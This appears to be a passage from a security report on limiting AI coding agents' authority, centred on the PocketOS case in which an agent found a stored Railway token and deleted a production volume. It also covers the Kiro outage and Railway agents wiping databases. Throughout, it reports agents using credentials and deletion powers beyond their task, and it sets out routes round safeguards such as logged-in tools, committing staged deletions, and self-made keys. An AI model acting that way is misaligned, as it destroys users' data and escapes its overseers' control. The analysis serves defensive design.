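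*Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026) describes a commercial version called Kody. The agent writes the name of a secret where the value should go, and Kody fills in the value as the request leaves. A person must approve each host that may receive the secret, and agents cannot change the list. This protects well against theft, because a manipulated agent cannot send the secret to an attacker's server.

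This protection would not have helped PocketOS, because its agent sent the request to the right server. Railway's public API accepts all operations at a single address. A proxy that held the account token and approved this address for domain changes would also have added the token to the deletion request, so the agent would not have had to search for it.

A proxy can limit what an agent does with a broad token if it examines each request as well as the address. Dodds writes that "Nothing downstream can make a broad token narrow", which is true of the token itself. PocketOS could have set up a proxy to forward only the two mutations that add and remove domains. This would have blocked `volumeDelete` and given PocketOS something close to the domains-only token that Railway did not offer. The proxy would have had to parse each request properly, because one GraphQL request can contain several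 mutations. This protection fails if a copy of the token stays in a file and the agent can reach the internet without going through the proxy. It also takes a lot of engineering for a small company that only occasionally changes a domain.

### Authority without a visible secret

A company can hide every secret from an agent and leave it as powerful as before. What an agent can do includes the operations that other programs will carry out for it:

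agent's authority = authority of the credentials it can read ∪ authority of the programs that act on its instructions

Hiding secrets reduces the number of credentials an agent can read. The agent can still use credentials through a proxy that adds a key to any request, a vault that accepts the developer's login, or any command-line tool with an open session.

Railway's guidance steers agents towards the second set. Railway tells a coding agent working in a user's terminal to use the Railway command-line tool, and describes this as the shortest path, with the user in control of the browser step. The user does control the login, but the tool then keeps a session on the machine, and any program running as the user can give the tool commands. When an admin logs in normally, that session can delete volumes.

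If PocketOS had deleted its stored token and its developers had logged in this way instead, the agent could still have attempted the same deletion through Railway's tool, using the option that skips the confirmation. The command would have contained no token, and a scanner would have found nothing wrong with the project. Keeping tokens out of files would not have removed the agent's power to delete. It is unknown whether PocketOS had such a session open in April.

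Railway tells agents to ask the user before removing or resizing a volume, but this is only a written instruction in the same briefing where Railway recommends the logged-in tool.

Abdelwahab presents Railway's remote MCP server, which uses OAuth and leaves no token on disk, as the safer option. The agent gets short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, which he says makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". An agent cannot call an operation that has no tool, but how much this protects the user depends on which tools the server offers and what access the user grants. An agent can also bypass the restriction if it has another way to reach Railway, such as an account token in an unrelated file.

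The Nx attackers also exploited a logged-in tool. Their malware stole tokens, but it uploaded what it found only where GitHub's command-line tool was installed and could create a repository on the victim's account. The tool worked as designed, but the user had never meant to authorise the malware to use it.

Hiding secrets is still worthwhile because it helps prevent them from being copied and used elsewhere. A thief who copies a token can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it, whereas a program that can only run a logged-in tool loses its access when it loses the machine. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that secrets behind vaults and proxies remain bearer tokens, unlike a token bound to a key that only its holder has. Neither hiding secrets nor binding tokens to keys limits an agent that misuses its access from the machine where it is supposed to work.

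### The confused deputy

The general problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

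One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user presumably had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with both its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one to use. The compiler's permission and its code for writing debugging output both had legitimate purposes. The error was applying the compiler's own permission to a file the user chose.

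In "The Confused Deputy," Norm Hardy considers whether Tymshare's compiler should have refused certain file names, but objects that someone would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. A list of credential files to hide from a coding agent has the same weakness. Tymshare instead added a way for a program to state which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

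Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to that file, even if they knew its name.

A capability combines a reference to a resource with the authority to act on it, but Railway's deletion request supplied these separately. An identifier specified the volume to delete, while the token granted authority over everything its owner could reach. With capabilities, the agent would have received a reference to only the staging volume for a staging task. A mistaken production identifier would then have been useless, and the agent would not have needed to understand the difference between the two environments.

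Hegelich and colleagues apply Hardy's argument to coding agents by treating the person who installed the agent as one master and the latest web page or tool description as the other. This describes prompt injection well but fits PocketOS less well, since no outsider supplied the volume's identifier or tricked the agent. The agent combined a task from one source with a token it found in another. Capabilities would not have prevented the deletion if PocketOS had left one for the production volume in a readable file.

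The description fits the logged-in tool and the proxy more closely. Each holds the developer's authority and takes instructions from the agent. If the tool receives only a command to delete a volume, it cannot distinguish a deletion the developer wanted from one the agent initiated.

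## Giving each agent its own identity

A company can distinguish an agent's actions from its developers' by giving the agent its own account. Aaron Rose of Check Point drew this lesson from the PocketOS deletion. He told ITPro that an agent needs a separate account, only the permissions its work requires, a behavioural baseline and a real-time audit trail. A behavioural baseline is a record of an account's normal activity, which software can compare with new activity. According to IT Security Guru, Rose's reasoning is that companies' account-management systems were not built for agents, which reason, chain actions together and may exist only briefly.

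Most of these measures would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion by themselves, because the agent sent its request with someone else's token.

### Users, services, workloads and agents

Rose contrasts agents with service accounts, but companies already use several kinds of identity for people and programs.

| Kind of identity | What it stands for | How it usually proves itself | Drawback when an agent uses it |
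|---|---|---|---|
| User account | One person | A password, or a token the person created | The agent's actions look like the person's |
| Service account | A program, or several | A stored key or password | Programs often share it, and anyone can copy the key |
| Workload identity | One running copy of a program | A short-lived credential, issued after a check on the program | It identifies the software, not the task or the person who set it |
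| Agent identity | One AI agent | Any of these methods | No settled standard exists |

The Railway token belonged to a user account. A workload identity would have left less for an agent to find because it doesn't rely on a long-lived secret. When a program starts, trusted software checks which program it is and where it is running, then issues a credential that soon expires. SPIFFE, one of the standards the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering, works this way. However, the check cannot distinguish a coding agent repairing a test from one about to delete a database, because both are the same program.

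An agent identity is an account or credential that belongs to one agent and is separate from any person's. A company can build one with existing technology, using a service account or a workload identity. What else to record about the agent is still an open question. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether these details should stay fixed or change with each task.

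### What a separate account provides

A separate account lets a company see which actions were the agent's. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 32% of respondents said they could "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The report's summary overstates this result by describing the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, since that group includes anyone who can do it fairly well. 69% of respondents agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them.

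The company can also restrict the agent without restricting the developer. An agent that works through a developer's account has every permission the developer needs. With separate accounts, the company can let the developer delete volumes without giving the agent that right. The company still has to limit the agent's permissions, because an agent with its own administrator account has just as much power as before.

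Finally, if an agent has its own identity, the company can shut off only that agent. Disabling a developer's account locks out the developer, and disabling a shared service account may also stop the build system. Among Baron's respondents, 49% said they would disable the agent's identity to limit its access, and 42% said they would shut down the computing environment in which it runs. Shutting down the environment stops the agent but leaves its permissions in place for the next one. Disabling an agent's account does not cancel other credentials the agent has found, so the stored Railway token at PocketOS would have kept working.

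### An agent with its own account that finds a token

Suppose PocketOS had followed Rose's advice and given its agent a Railway account that could change settings in staging but delete nothing. The agent runs into the credential mismatch, searches the files, finds the same account token and sends it in a request instead of its own credential. Railway's API looks up who created the token, checks that person's role and deletes the volume. The limits on the agent's account have no effect because the request doesn't refer to that account.

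Attribution fails at the same moment, because Railway's records would link the deletion to the token's owner and show no activity from the agent's account. An investigator who relied on the new accounts to tell people from agents would wrongly suspect the owner first.

*How an AI Agent Deleted a Production Database in Nine Seconds* (Hewlett, 2026) calls the incident an AI identity failure, partly because Railway's API could not tell an agent from a human. Hewlett works for Saviynt, which sells identity management. He quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who wrote that when a customer or their agent authenticates and calls delete, "we will honor that request". Hewlett is right about the API, but Railway would have needed a way to recognise agents before it could treat them more strictly, and a bearer token does not show whether an agent is using it.

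The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude didn't go rogue. Permissions did* warns that an identity with broad access to files can "quietly accumulate the rights of every credential it can see". Giving an agent its own identity therefore prevents a deletion like this only if the agent cannot reach any credential with broader permissions, or if the service refuses credentials that belong to someone else.

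| Situation | Whose permissions the service checks | Does the deletion go through? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a restricted account and can reach no other credential | The agent's | No |
| The agent has a restricted account but finds a broad bearer token | The token owner's | Yes |
| The agent has a restricted account and finds a token that works only with its owner's key | Nobody's, because the service rejects the token | No, unless the agent can also use the key |
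| The agent runs with an engineer's permissions | The engineer's | Yes, if the engineer may delete |

Railway's account tokens are bearer tokens, so PocketOS could only have worked on what its agent could reach.

A separate account can help with that too, if the agent has one on the developer's machine as well as at Railway. A coding agent normally shares the developer's operating-system account. With its own account, it could not open files that the developer had kept private. Like a container, a separate account would have protected the token only if the file containing it was outside the project folder. The agent's account on the machine would probably have mattered more than its account at Railway, although discussions of agent identity focus on accounts with online services.

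### The Kiro outage

An agent can have too much authority without finding a token. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The four people said the agent had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". According to employees, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

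In a published reply, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, "not AI as the story claims". It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also said that no customer contacted it about the interruption and that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

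The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and it offers no alternative to the 13-hour figure. The accounts differ more sharply on a second incident. The Financial Times reports that another Amazon AI tool caused an earlier disruption, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had previously told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, so both statements could be true if the failure was internal.

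Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to downplay the role of its AI tools in incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the staff meeting about them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

On permissions, though, Amazon's explanation supports giving agents separate identities. Kiro had no role of its own, so the mistake in the engineer's role also gave Kiro too much access. Kiro didn't need another credential to delete the environment, so a separate account without that permission would have blocked the deletion. At PocketOS, a separate account would not have prevented the deletion as long as the agent could still reach the stored token.

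Even in Kiro's case, the benefit of a separate account depends on its permissions. If the engineers had asked Kiro to repair the environment, they might have given its account permission to rebuild it, which can include deleting it. Kiro could then still have deleted the environment, though the deletion would have been recorded under its own account. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

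### Baselines and alerts against a single request

Rose's third demand might have produced a warning at PocketOS, but only if the baseline covered the token rather than the agent's account. The deletion request did not use the agent's account, so a baseline for that account would have shown nothing unusual. A baseline for the token could have worked because PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domains, so the first attempt to delete a volume with it would have stood out.

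The warning would still have come too late, because Railway's API carried out deletions immediately at the time. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, conducted by the research firm EMA for the security company Cequence. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% said they needed hours and manual work. Even a response within minutes would not prevent an immediate deletion, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes without any alert.

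Alerts are more useful when harm builds up gradually, such as when an agent copies customer records in batches. They also help when a deletion can be undone, because the company only has to notice it before the undo period ends. At PocketOS, monitoring software could have reacted earlier, when the agent opened the file containing the token. It is unclear whether Crane's nine seconds include that step. A person could hardly have intervened that quickly, but software that automatically stopped the agent might have.

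A baseline can prevent a deletion only if the software holds unusual requests until someone approves them, and false alarms then become a problem. In the earlier example, a company's agents run 5,000 sessions a year and make 2.5 unauthorised uses of a credential. If each session contains 100 actions, the software checks 500,000 actions a year. A false alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce 500 false alarms, or 200 for each unauthorised use. A small team could review two false alarms per working day, but after dismissing 200 of them, its members may well dismiss a real alarm too.

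These figures are invented, and the real rate would depend on how regular the activity is. Domain changes are easy to describe as a pattern, but a general coding agent may do something new every hour, and a new agent has no history. In Okta's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial* (2026), the head of security at the alarm company ADT raises the same difficulty about permissions, asking how a company can work out what an agent needs if its behaviour is unpredictable. He wants alerts, but also human approval for riskier actions and a quick way to disable an agent.

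### What an audit trail would have settled

A complete record of the PocketOS session would have shown details that are still unknown, such as which credential failed to match and what the agent wrote before it sent the request. It would not have prevented the deletion. Rose's fourth demand therefore helps a company investigate an incident, and helps prevent later ones only once the company knows what to change.

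Many companies lack such records. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has let business customers' security teams retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions, including those on developers' own machines. PocketOS used Cursor, so this would not have covered its agent. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), which draws on data from the security company Token Security, adds that activity logs alone cannot show whether an agent's access is legitimate. A log of the PocketOS request would have recorded a valid token and a successful deletion, so a reviewer would have had to know what the token was for to see a problem.

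### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Official guidance on agent identity is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues wrote their paper to gather opinions on a planned NIST project, and the comment period closed on 2 April 2026, about three weeks before the PocketOS deletion. The project would show how existing standards can distinguish agents from people, grant agents permissions, link them to the users they act for and record what they do. Software development and deployment is one of three possible use cases. The project would cover agents inside a company but not those from untrusted outside sources.

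Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Booth and colleagues do not ask specifically about an agent that finds another person's credential, though they plan to draw on NIST's existing guidance about the theft and misuse of tokens. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session in November. At that point the demonstration project was still being planned.

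OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, described a risk closer to the PocketOS case before it happened. OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts and published it that December. The list includes a category called "Identity and Privilege Abuse", which OWASP's announcement illustrates with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. PocketOS's token had not leaked to an outsider, but it also let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope.

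PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of that category, recommends short-lived credentials limited to one task, and separate authorisation for each action. If these measures had been applied only to the agent's own credential, they would not have reduced what the stored token could do.

### How companies identify their agents

*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running in* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs. About a third said each agent had its own identity. Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten had not worked out how agents' credentials should function.

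Baron's figures are similar. Her respondents could choose several answers, and 36% said agents had a dedicated identity, 43% said they used a shared service account, and 31% said they worked under a person's identity. When asked what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% named the agent's own permissions, while 23% named those of the person making the request, so some companies apparently give an agent its own identity without giving it separate permissions.

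The EMA survey results were more favourable, with 54.5% of leaders saying they require and enforce a unique identity for every agent. Senior staff may be describing policy more than practice. Pogorelec mentions that risk in Postman's data, where executives and directors made up a larger share of respondents from companies that design their APIs before other software. Those companies were more likely to give every agent an identity, yet 43.2% of them also let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of other companies. The companies that design APIs first also run more agents, which may explain both results.

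Separate identities can also create new risks. Each usually comes with a credential that somebody has to store, and only 9% of Postman's respondents had a process for retiring an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that an agent can outlive its purpose and keep its access indefinitely. Another agent could then find its abandoned key.

### The case for ordinary service accounts

Sceptics doubt that agents need a new category of identity. The Identity Defined Security Alliance argues that agents increase and speed up existing access risks rather than creating a new kind, and that an inexperienced intern with the same token could have caused the same loss. A service account reserved for one agent, with narrow permissions and a named owner, already lets a company trace the agent's actions, limit its access and revoke that access separately. On this view, the problem is that companies share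 these accounts and give them too many permissions.

The alliance still recommends that each agent have its own identity, so it disagrees with Rose mainly about whether that is a new kind of identity. The distinction would have made no practical difference to PocketOS, because Railway's API does not apply different rules to service accounts and agent accounts, and neither would have stopped the agent from using the stored token.

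Rose's better argument concerns how agents use permissions. A conventional program calls only the operations its programmers wrote into it, so excess permissions usually go unused. Hewlett makes a similar point about people, who tend to use only the functions they need. An agent, however, can compose any request its credential allows, including one nobody expected. Excess permissions that posed little risk on a deployment script's account can therefore be dangerous on an agent's. This is a reason to set tighter limits, which an ordinary service account can enforce.

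Service accounts are inadequate when one agent works for several people. If ten developers use a coding agent through the same account, the service logs every action under the agent's name, and the account needs permissions for anything any of the ten might ask for. A separate account for each pairing of developer and agent would solve this but leave more accounts to maintain. The alternative is a token that names both the agent and the person it is acting for.

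## Tokens that record a delegation and work only for their holder

A token can name both the agent and the person the agent is acting for, but a bearer token still works for anyone who finds it, regardless of the names in it. The token also has to limit what its holder may do, and the service has to check who is sending it. Three OAuth extensions meet these needs. All are standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical rules for the internet in numbered documents called RFCs.

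### Exchanging two tokens for one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a program trades one or two existing tokens for a new one. The trade takes place at an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a domain:

1. The developer logs in and receives a token that identifies her. It can include a field called `may_act`, which names the agent that may act for her.
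2. The agent's software proves the agent's own identity and receives a second token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the authorization server, along with the service it wants to call and the access it wants there.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this developer, and how much to allow.
5. The server issues a new token that names the developer as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent sends only this token to the service.

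If the software sends only the developer's token in step 3, the new token identifies only the developer, and the service cannot tell the agent apart from her. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The account token had the same effect at PocketOS.

A careful server would apply this rule in step 4:

authority of the new token = what the developer may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

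RFC 8693 lets each server decide whether to apply this rule. A server may even skip checking which program is asking for the exchange, so anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Revoking the developer's original token does not automatically cancel the new one, so the new token should expire quickly.

When one agent passes work to another, the new token can list the earlier agents as well. The list helps an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it does not restrict the last agent in the chain, because the service must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when it decides what to allow.

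### Permissions for one operation on one resource

OAuth normally expresses permissions as short labels called scopes. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives an example of a delegation token for an agent that maintains factory equipment. The token has the scope `actuator:write`, which is much narrower than permission to manage the whole plant. But the token names only a manufacturing API and no particular machine, so nothing in it would stop the agent from operating every actuator that the API controls. Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, recommends that such tokens expire after 5 to 60 minutes.

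*RFC 9396*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured list of permissions. Each entry has a type and can specify actions, locations and the identifier of a single resource. Every action in an entry applies to every location and kind of data listed there, but does not carry over to other entries. This gives a service a standard way to let an agent read in production but delete only in staging.

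The standard supplies only the format, so each service has to define its own permission types. An authorization server must reject any unknown type. Railway would therefore have had to define a type for domains before PocketOS could use one.

### Tying a token to a key

*RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a way to make a token useless to anyone who merely copies it. DPoP uses a pair of cryptographic keys. A program signs data with its private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

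The program signs a short proof with its private key when it asks for a token, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. The program then signs a new proof for every request. Each proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short value computed from it). Someone who has the token but not the private key cannot produce a valid proof.

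### An example token

The following hypothetical token combines all three standards. It lets an agent that manages domains act for the founder of a rental software company.

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.host.example",
  "aud": "https://api.host.example",
  "sub": "founder@rentals.example",
  "act": { "sub": "domain-agent" },
  "exp": 1777046400,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "custom_domain",
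    "actions": ["add", "remove"],
    "identifier": "production-website"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Xk29fQ7..." }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The server that issued the token |
| `aud` | The service the token is meant for |
| `sub` | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| `act` | The agent that is acting for that person |
| `exp` | The expiry time, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. Here it is 16:00 UTC on 24 April 2026 |
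| `authorization_details` | The permitted operations and the resource they apply to |
| `cnf` | The fingerprint of the public key that must match every proof |

The authorization server signs the whole token, so an agent cannot add a permission or change the expiry time without invalidating the signature.

### The PocketOS request with this token

Suppose PocketOS's coding agent had found this token in the unrelated file instead of the account token, and had sent the same request to delete the volume. A service that supports the three standards would make these checks:

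1. **Is the token genuine and current?** If the agent finds it before 16:00, it passes. A one-hour token left over from an earlier domain change would fail here.
2. **Does the request use the token correctly?** The agent's request contained the word "Bearer", but this token has a key fingerprint. The service must reject a key-bound token that arrives as a bearer token, so the original request fails at this check.
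3. **Does the sender have the right key?** The agent might read the documentation, create its own pair of keys and try again with a signed proof. The proof could have the right method, address and time, and even the right hash, because the agent has the token. But the fingerprint of the agent's key does not match the one in the token. The service refuses with an error such as "Invalid DPoP key binding".
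4. **Does the token cover the operation?** Only a program that can use the domain agent's key gets this far. The service compares `volumeDelete` with the permitted actions, which are adding and removing domains, and refuses.

A service may make some of these checks in a different order, which would change the error message but not the outcome. The next table shows the effects of the key and the narrow permission separately.

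| Token in the file | The agent has only the token | The agent can also use the key |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer token with full access | Volume deleted | No key needed |
| Bearer token for domains only | Refused, wrong operation | No key needed |
| Key-bound token with full access | Refused, no valid proof | Volume deleted |
| Key-bound token for domains only | Refused, no valid proof | Refused, wrong operation |

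The narrow permission would have prevented the deletion with or without a key. But without a key, the coding agent could still have used the domains-only token to take a customer's website offline. The key also makes the `act` field more reliable, because with a bearer token the records would list the domain agent as the sender no matter who had sent the request.

These protections depend on the service enforcing them. Fett and colleagues point out that a service that supports only bearer tokens would probably accept a key-bound token as a bearer token and ignore the fingerprint.

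### An agent that can use the key

Key binding doesn't protect a token if the agent can read the private key. A program for managing domains might keep its key in an ordinary file beside its token. Crane says the PocketOS agent went looking for a credential, so it might well have found both and signed a valid proof.

Secure hardware, such as the security chip in many laptops, can hold a private key that no program can copy, but programs can still use the hardware to sign things. Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem in web applications, where malicious code running inside the application can use its key without seeing it. They write that there is "most likely no feasible defense" at this level other than keeping the malicious code out. A coding agent could likewise use a key it can't see if the process that holds the key signs for any program the developer runs. If Railway bound its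 sessions to keys, its command-line tool would be such a process, because it would sign a command to delete a volume like any other command.

Even a more selective signing process could not distinguish adding a domain from deleting a database if it received only the data for the DPoP proof. The proof covers a request's method and address but not its contents, and Railway's API accepts every operation at a single address. The standard allows extensions that cover more of the request.

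An agent that can use the key only briefly might also sign proofs dated in the future and save them for later. Services can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a fresh random value that they supply.

Key binding is more useful against thieves who use stolen tokens on other machines. The Nx attackers copied tokens from developers' machines, and the copies would have been useless if the tokens had been bound to keys in secure hardware.

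### Railway's browser login for agents

Railway already offers agents a form of delegated access through its remote MCP server. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) announced the server on 17 April, a week before the PocketOS deletion. When a coding tool such as Cursor first connects, the user logs in through a browser window and chooses which workspaces or projects to share. The tool then receives an access token that is valid for at most one hour.

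This is much safer to leave with an agent than PocketOS's account token, which covered every workspace and worked until someone deleted it. A user can also revoke one application's access without affecting any other. The server does not accept project tokens, the narrowest of Railway's API tokens, because Railway wants a user's identity for billing and audit records. An agent therefore always acts on behalf of a person.

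But Railway does not bind these tokens to a key. Its *Login & Tokens* page describes OAuth access tokens as bearer tokens. The page also says an application can obtain a refresh token and trade it for new access tokens without asking the user again. A refresh token lasts a year and each replacement lasts another year, so an application in regular use can keep its access indefinitely. If the user revokes that access, the refresh token stops working at once, but an access token already in use can remain valid for up to an hour. The access token's short lifetime helps against a thief who finds an old one, but does little against an agent that holds a current one and can delete something in seconds.

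### What an agent can delete through Railway's tools

Abdelwahab argues that the MCP server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. In April the server had seven tools, which could identify the user, list projects, list services, create a project, redeploy a service, commit changes and pass a request to Railway's own AI agent. None could delete a volume directly, so an agent with no other access to Railway could not have sent the PocketOS deletion request.

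The last two tools weaken the claim considerably. `railway-agent` passes a plain-language request to the agent that powers Railway's dashboard. Railway says this agent "has access to the same primitives you do" and can act across an entire project. A short list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what a coding agent can do.

Abdelwahab answers that Railway's agent stages every destructive operation, so it takes effect only after the user has reviewed it. But the MCP server also has a tool, `accept-deploy`, that commits staged changes. Going by the documentation, a coding agent could ask Railway's agent to remove a database and then commit the removal itself. Railway marks both `accept-deploy` and the tool for calling its agent as destructive, and coding tools that respect the marking ask the user before running them. The protection then depends on the coding tool and the user's answer,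 not on which tools the server offers.

Customers' reports about Railway's agent are mixed. In May, danniel-porto (2026) feared that it had wiped a database volume while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the removal as discarded and never applied, so staging the change apparently prevented the deletion. johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, reports that the agent deleted a database and its volume after being asked to analyse a connection error. The customer later marked the thread as solved without a reply from Railway, and may also have mistaken a staged removal for a completed one.

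*Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) reports the most damaging case, in which a customer delegated the setup of a new application to Railway's own agent, and the agent connected it to the production database instead of a new one. The application then overwrote the production data, and the customer had no backup. A list of prohibited deletions would not have caught this, because the agent changed a setting rather than deleting a volume, and any useful agent needs to change settings. Railway's support bot declined to restore the data because the company counts its agent's actions on a customer's behalf as "user-initiated", so the customer bore the loss.

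Railway has since added many more tools, some of which delete things directly.

| How the agent connects | Whose login it uses | What it can delete |
|---|---|---|
| Remote server, April 2026 | A browser login for that tool | Nothing directly, but possibly anything that Railway's agent can stage |
| Remote server, later in 2026 | The developer's command-line login by default, or a separate browser login | Database backups, database indexes, automations and feature flags |
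| Local server | The developer's command-line login | Volumes, services, domains and storage buckets |

The ability to delete backups is the most worrying addition, because customers need backups to recover from other mistakes. Railway requires approval for some of the database tools. It also advises customers to keep agents away from production where possible, which suggests that agents can do serious harm there.

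Railway's setup command now connects a coding tool through the developer's existing command-line session, unless the developer adds an option to request a separate login. This is convenient and keeps tokens out of configuration files, but it gives the agent access to whatever the developer's session can reach, instead of the workspaces or projects the developer would have selected for it.

### The Agent Authenticator

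In November 2026, Ganesan proposed a fuller answer modelled on passkeys. A passkey replaces a person's password for a website with a private key that is unique to that site and kept in secure hardware. The browser matches each key to its site, so a fake site cannot trick the person into using the real site's key. Agents cannot use passkeys directly because a person has to confirm each login.

In Ganesan's design, a program called the Agent Authenticator runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox and holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with one key for each service. The authenticator gets the identity of the service the agent is contacting from the software that runs the agent, not from the model. A person then signs a mandate with their passkey. The mandate specifies the agent's key, the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, whether the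 agent may delegate to another agent, and an expiry date.

For a routine action, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs. For a risky one, it first sends a description of that exact action to the person's phone or computer. The person's passkey signs the approval and the action's details together, so the agent cannot reuse the approval for something else. The service then checks the signature, the mandate, any required approval, and a counter that must rise with every use. If the counter fails to rise, which suggests that someone has copied the key, the service revokes the credential. If all the checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

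For that last step to be safe on a service like Railway's API, the token itself would have to be limited to the approved action, because a DPoP proof does not cover a request's contents. Otherwise an agent with approval to add a domain could use the resulting token to delete a volume.

If PocketOS had used this design, its founder could have signed a mandate for staging only, or one that required his approval for every deletion. The coding agent would have had no authority of its own to delete the production volume. But the account token in the unrelated file would still have worked, unless Railway had stopped accepting bearer tokens or PocketOS had deleted that token. For older services, Ganesan would let the authenticator obtain ordinary tokens and keep them away from the model.

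Nobody has shown that the design works in practice. Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements of speed or usability. In an informal security analysis, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five past incidents and contained the other two. But those five incidents all involved attackers, and they do not include the PocketOS deletion.

Ganesan also acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process asked for a signature. The authenticator is meant to sign only for programs it started, but someone with administrator rights can defeat that check. The check does not stop an overeager agent either, because the agent is one of the programs it allows. Only the mandate and the approvals restrain such an agent. Ganesan notes that more study is needed on whether people read approval requests carefully.

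### The standards in late 2026

Token exchange has been a proposed standard since 2020, and structured permissions and DPoP since 2023, but there is no agreed way to use them together for agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in April, explains that existing standards do not define one consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person, so different systems do it differently. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June draft, notes that RFC 9396, the standard for structured permissions, gives a program no standard way to discover how a service's permission types work, so developers have to find out separately for each service. Both drafts are proposals by individuals and not finished standards.

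Ganesan surveys the other efforts, with an eye to the gaps that the new design is meant to fill:

| Effort | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP authorization | Lets an agent's software log in to an MCP server through OAuth | In use. It issues bearer tokens by default, with DPoP as an extension |
| Identity Assertion grant | Lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent may reach for a user | Fourth numbered revision of an IETF draft, already adopted by business login providers and used in MCP |
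| AI Identity Management System (AIMS) | Combines existing standards and treats an agent as a workload | Draft of an IETF working group |
| AAuth | Gives each agent its own key, with which it signs every request | Individual draft, in its eleventh numbered revision |

The Identity Assertion grant is the closest of these drafts to wide use. It helps a large company control its agents centrally, but it starts from the user's login and carries no evidence about the agent's own key. A company as small as PocketOS may not have a central login system that the grant could use.

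Nobody appears to have counted how many services accept key-bound tokens or structured permissions. The best clue is Skverer's October 2025 survey, in which only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth at all. DPoP extends OAuth, so even fewer servers must have supported it. A company can adopt agent identities and mandates, but it cannot make its suppliers check them. Railway still tells developers in its documentation to have their scripts send an API token as a bearer token.

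## Approval, delayed deletion and separate backups

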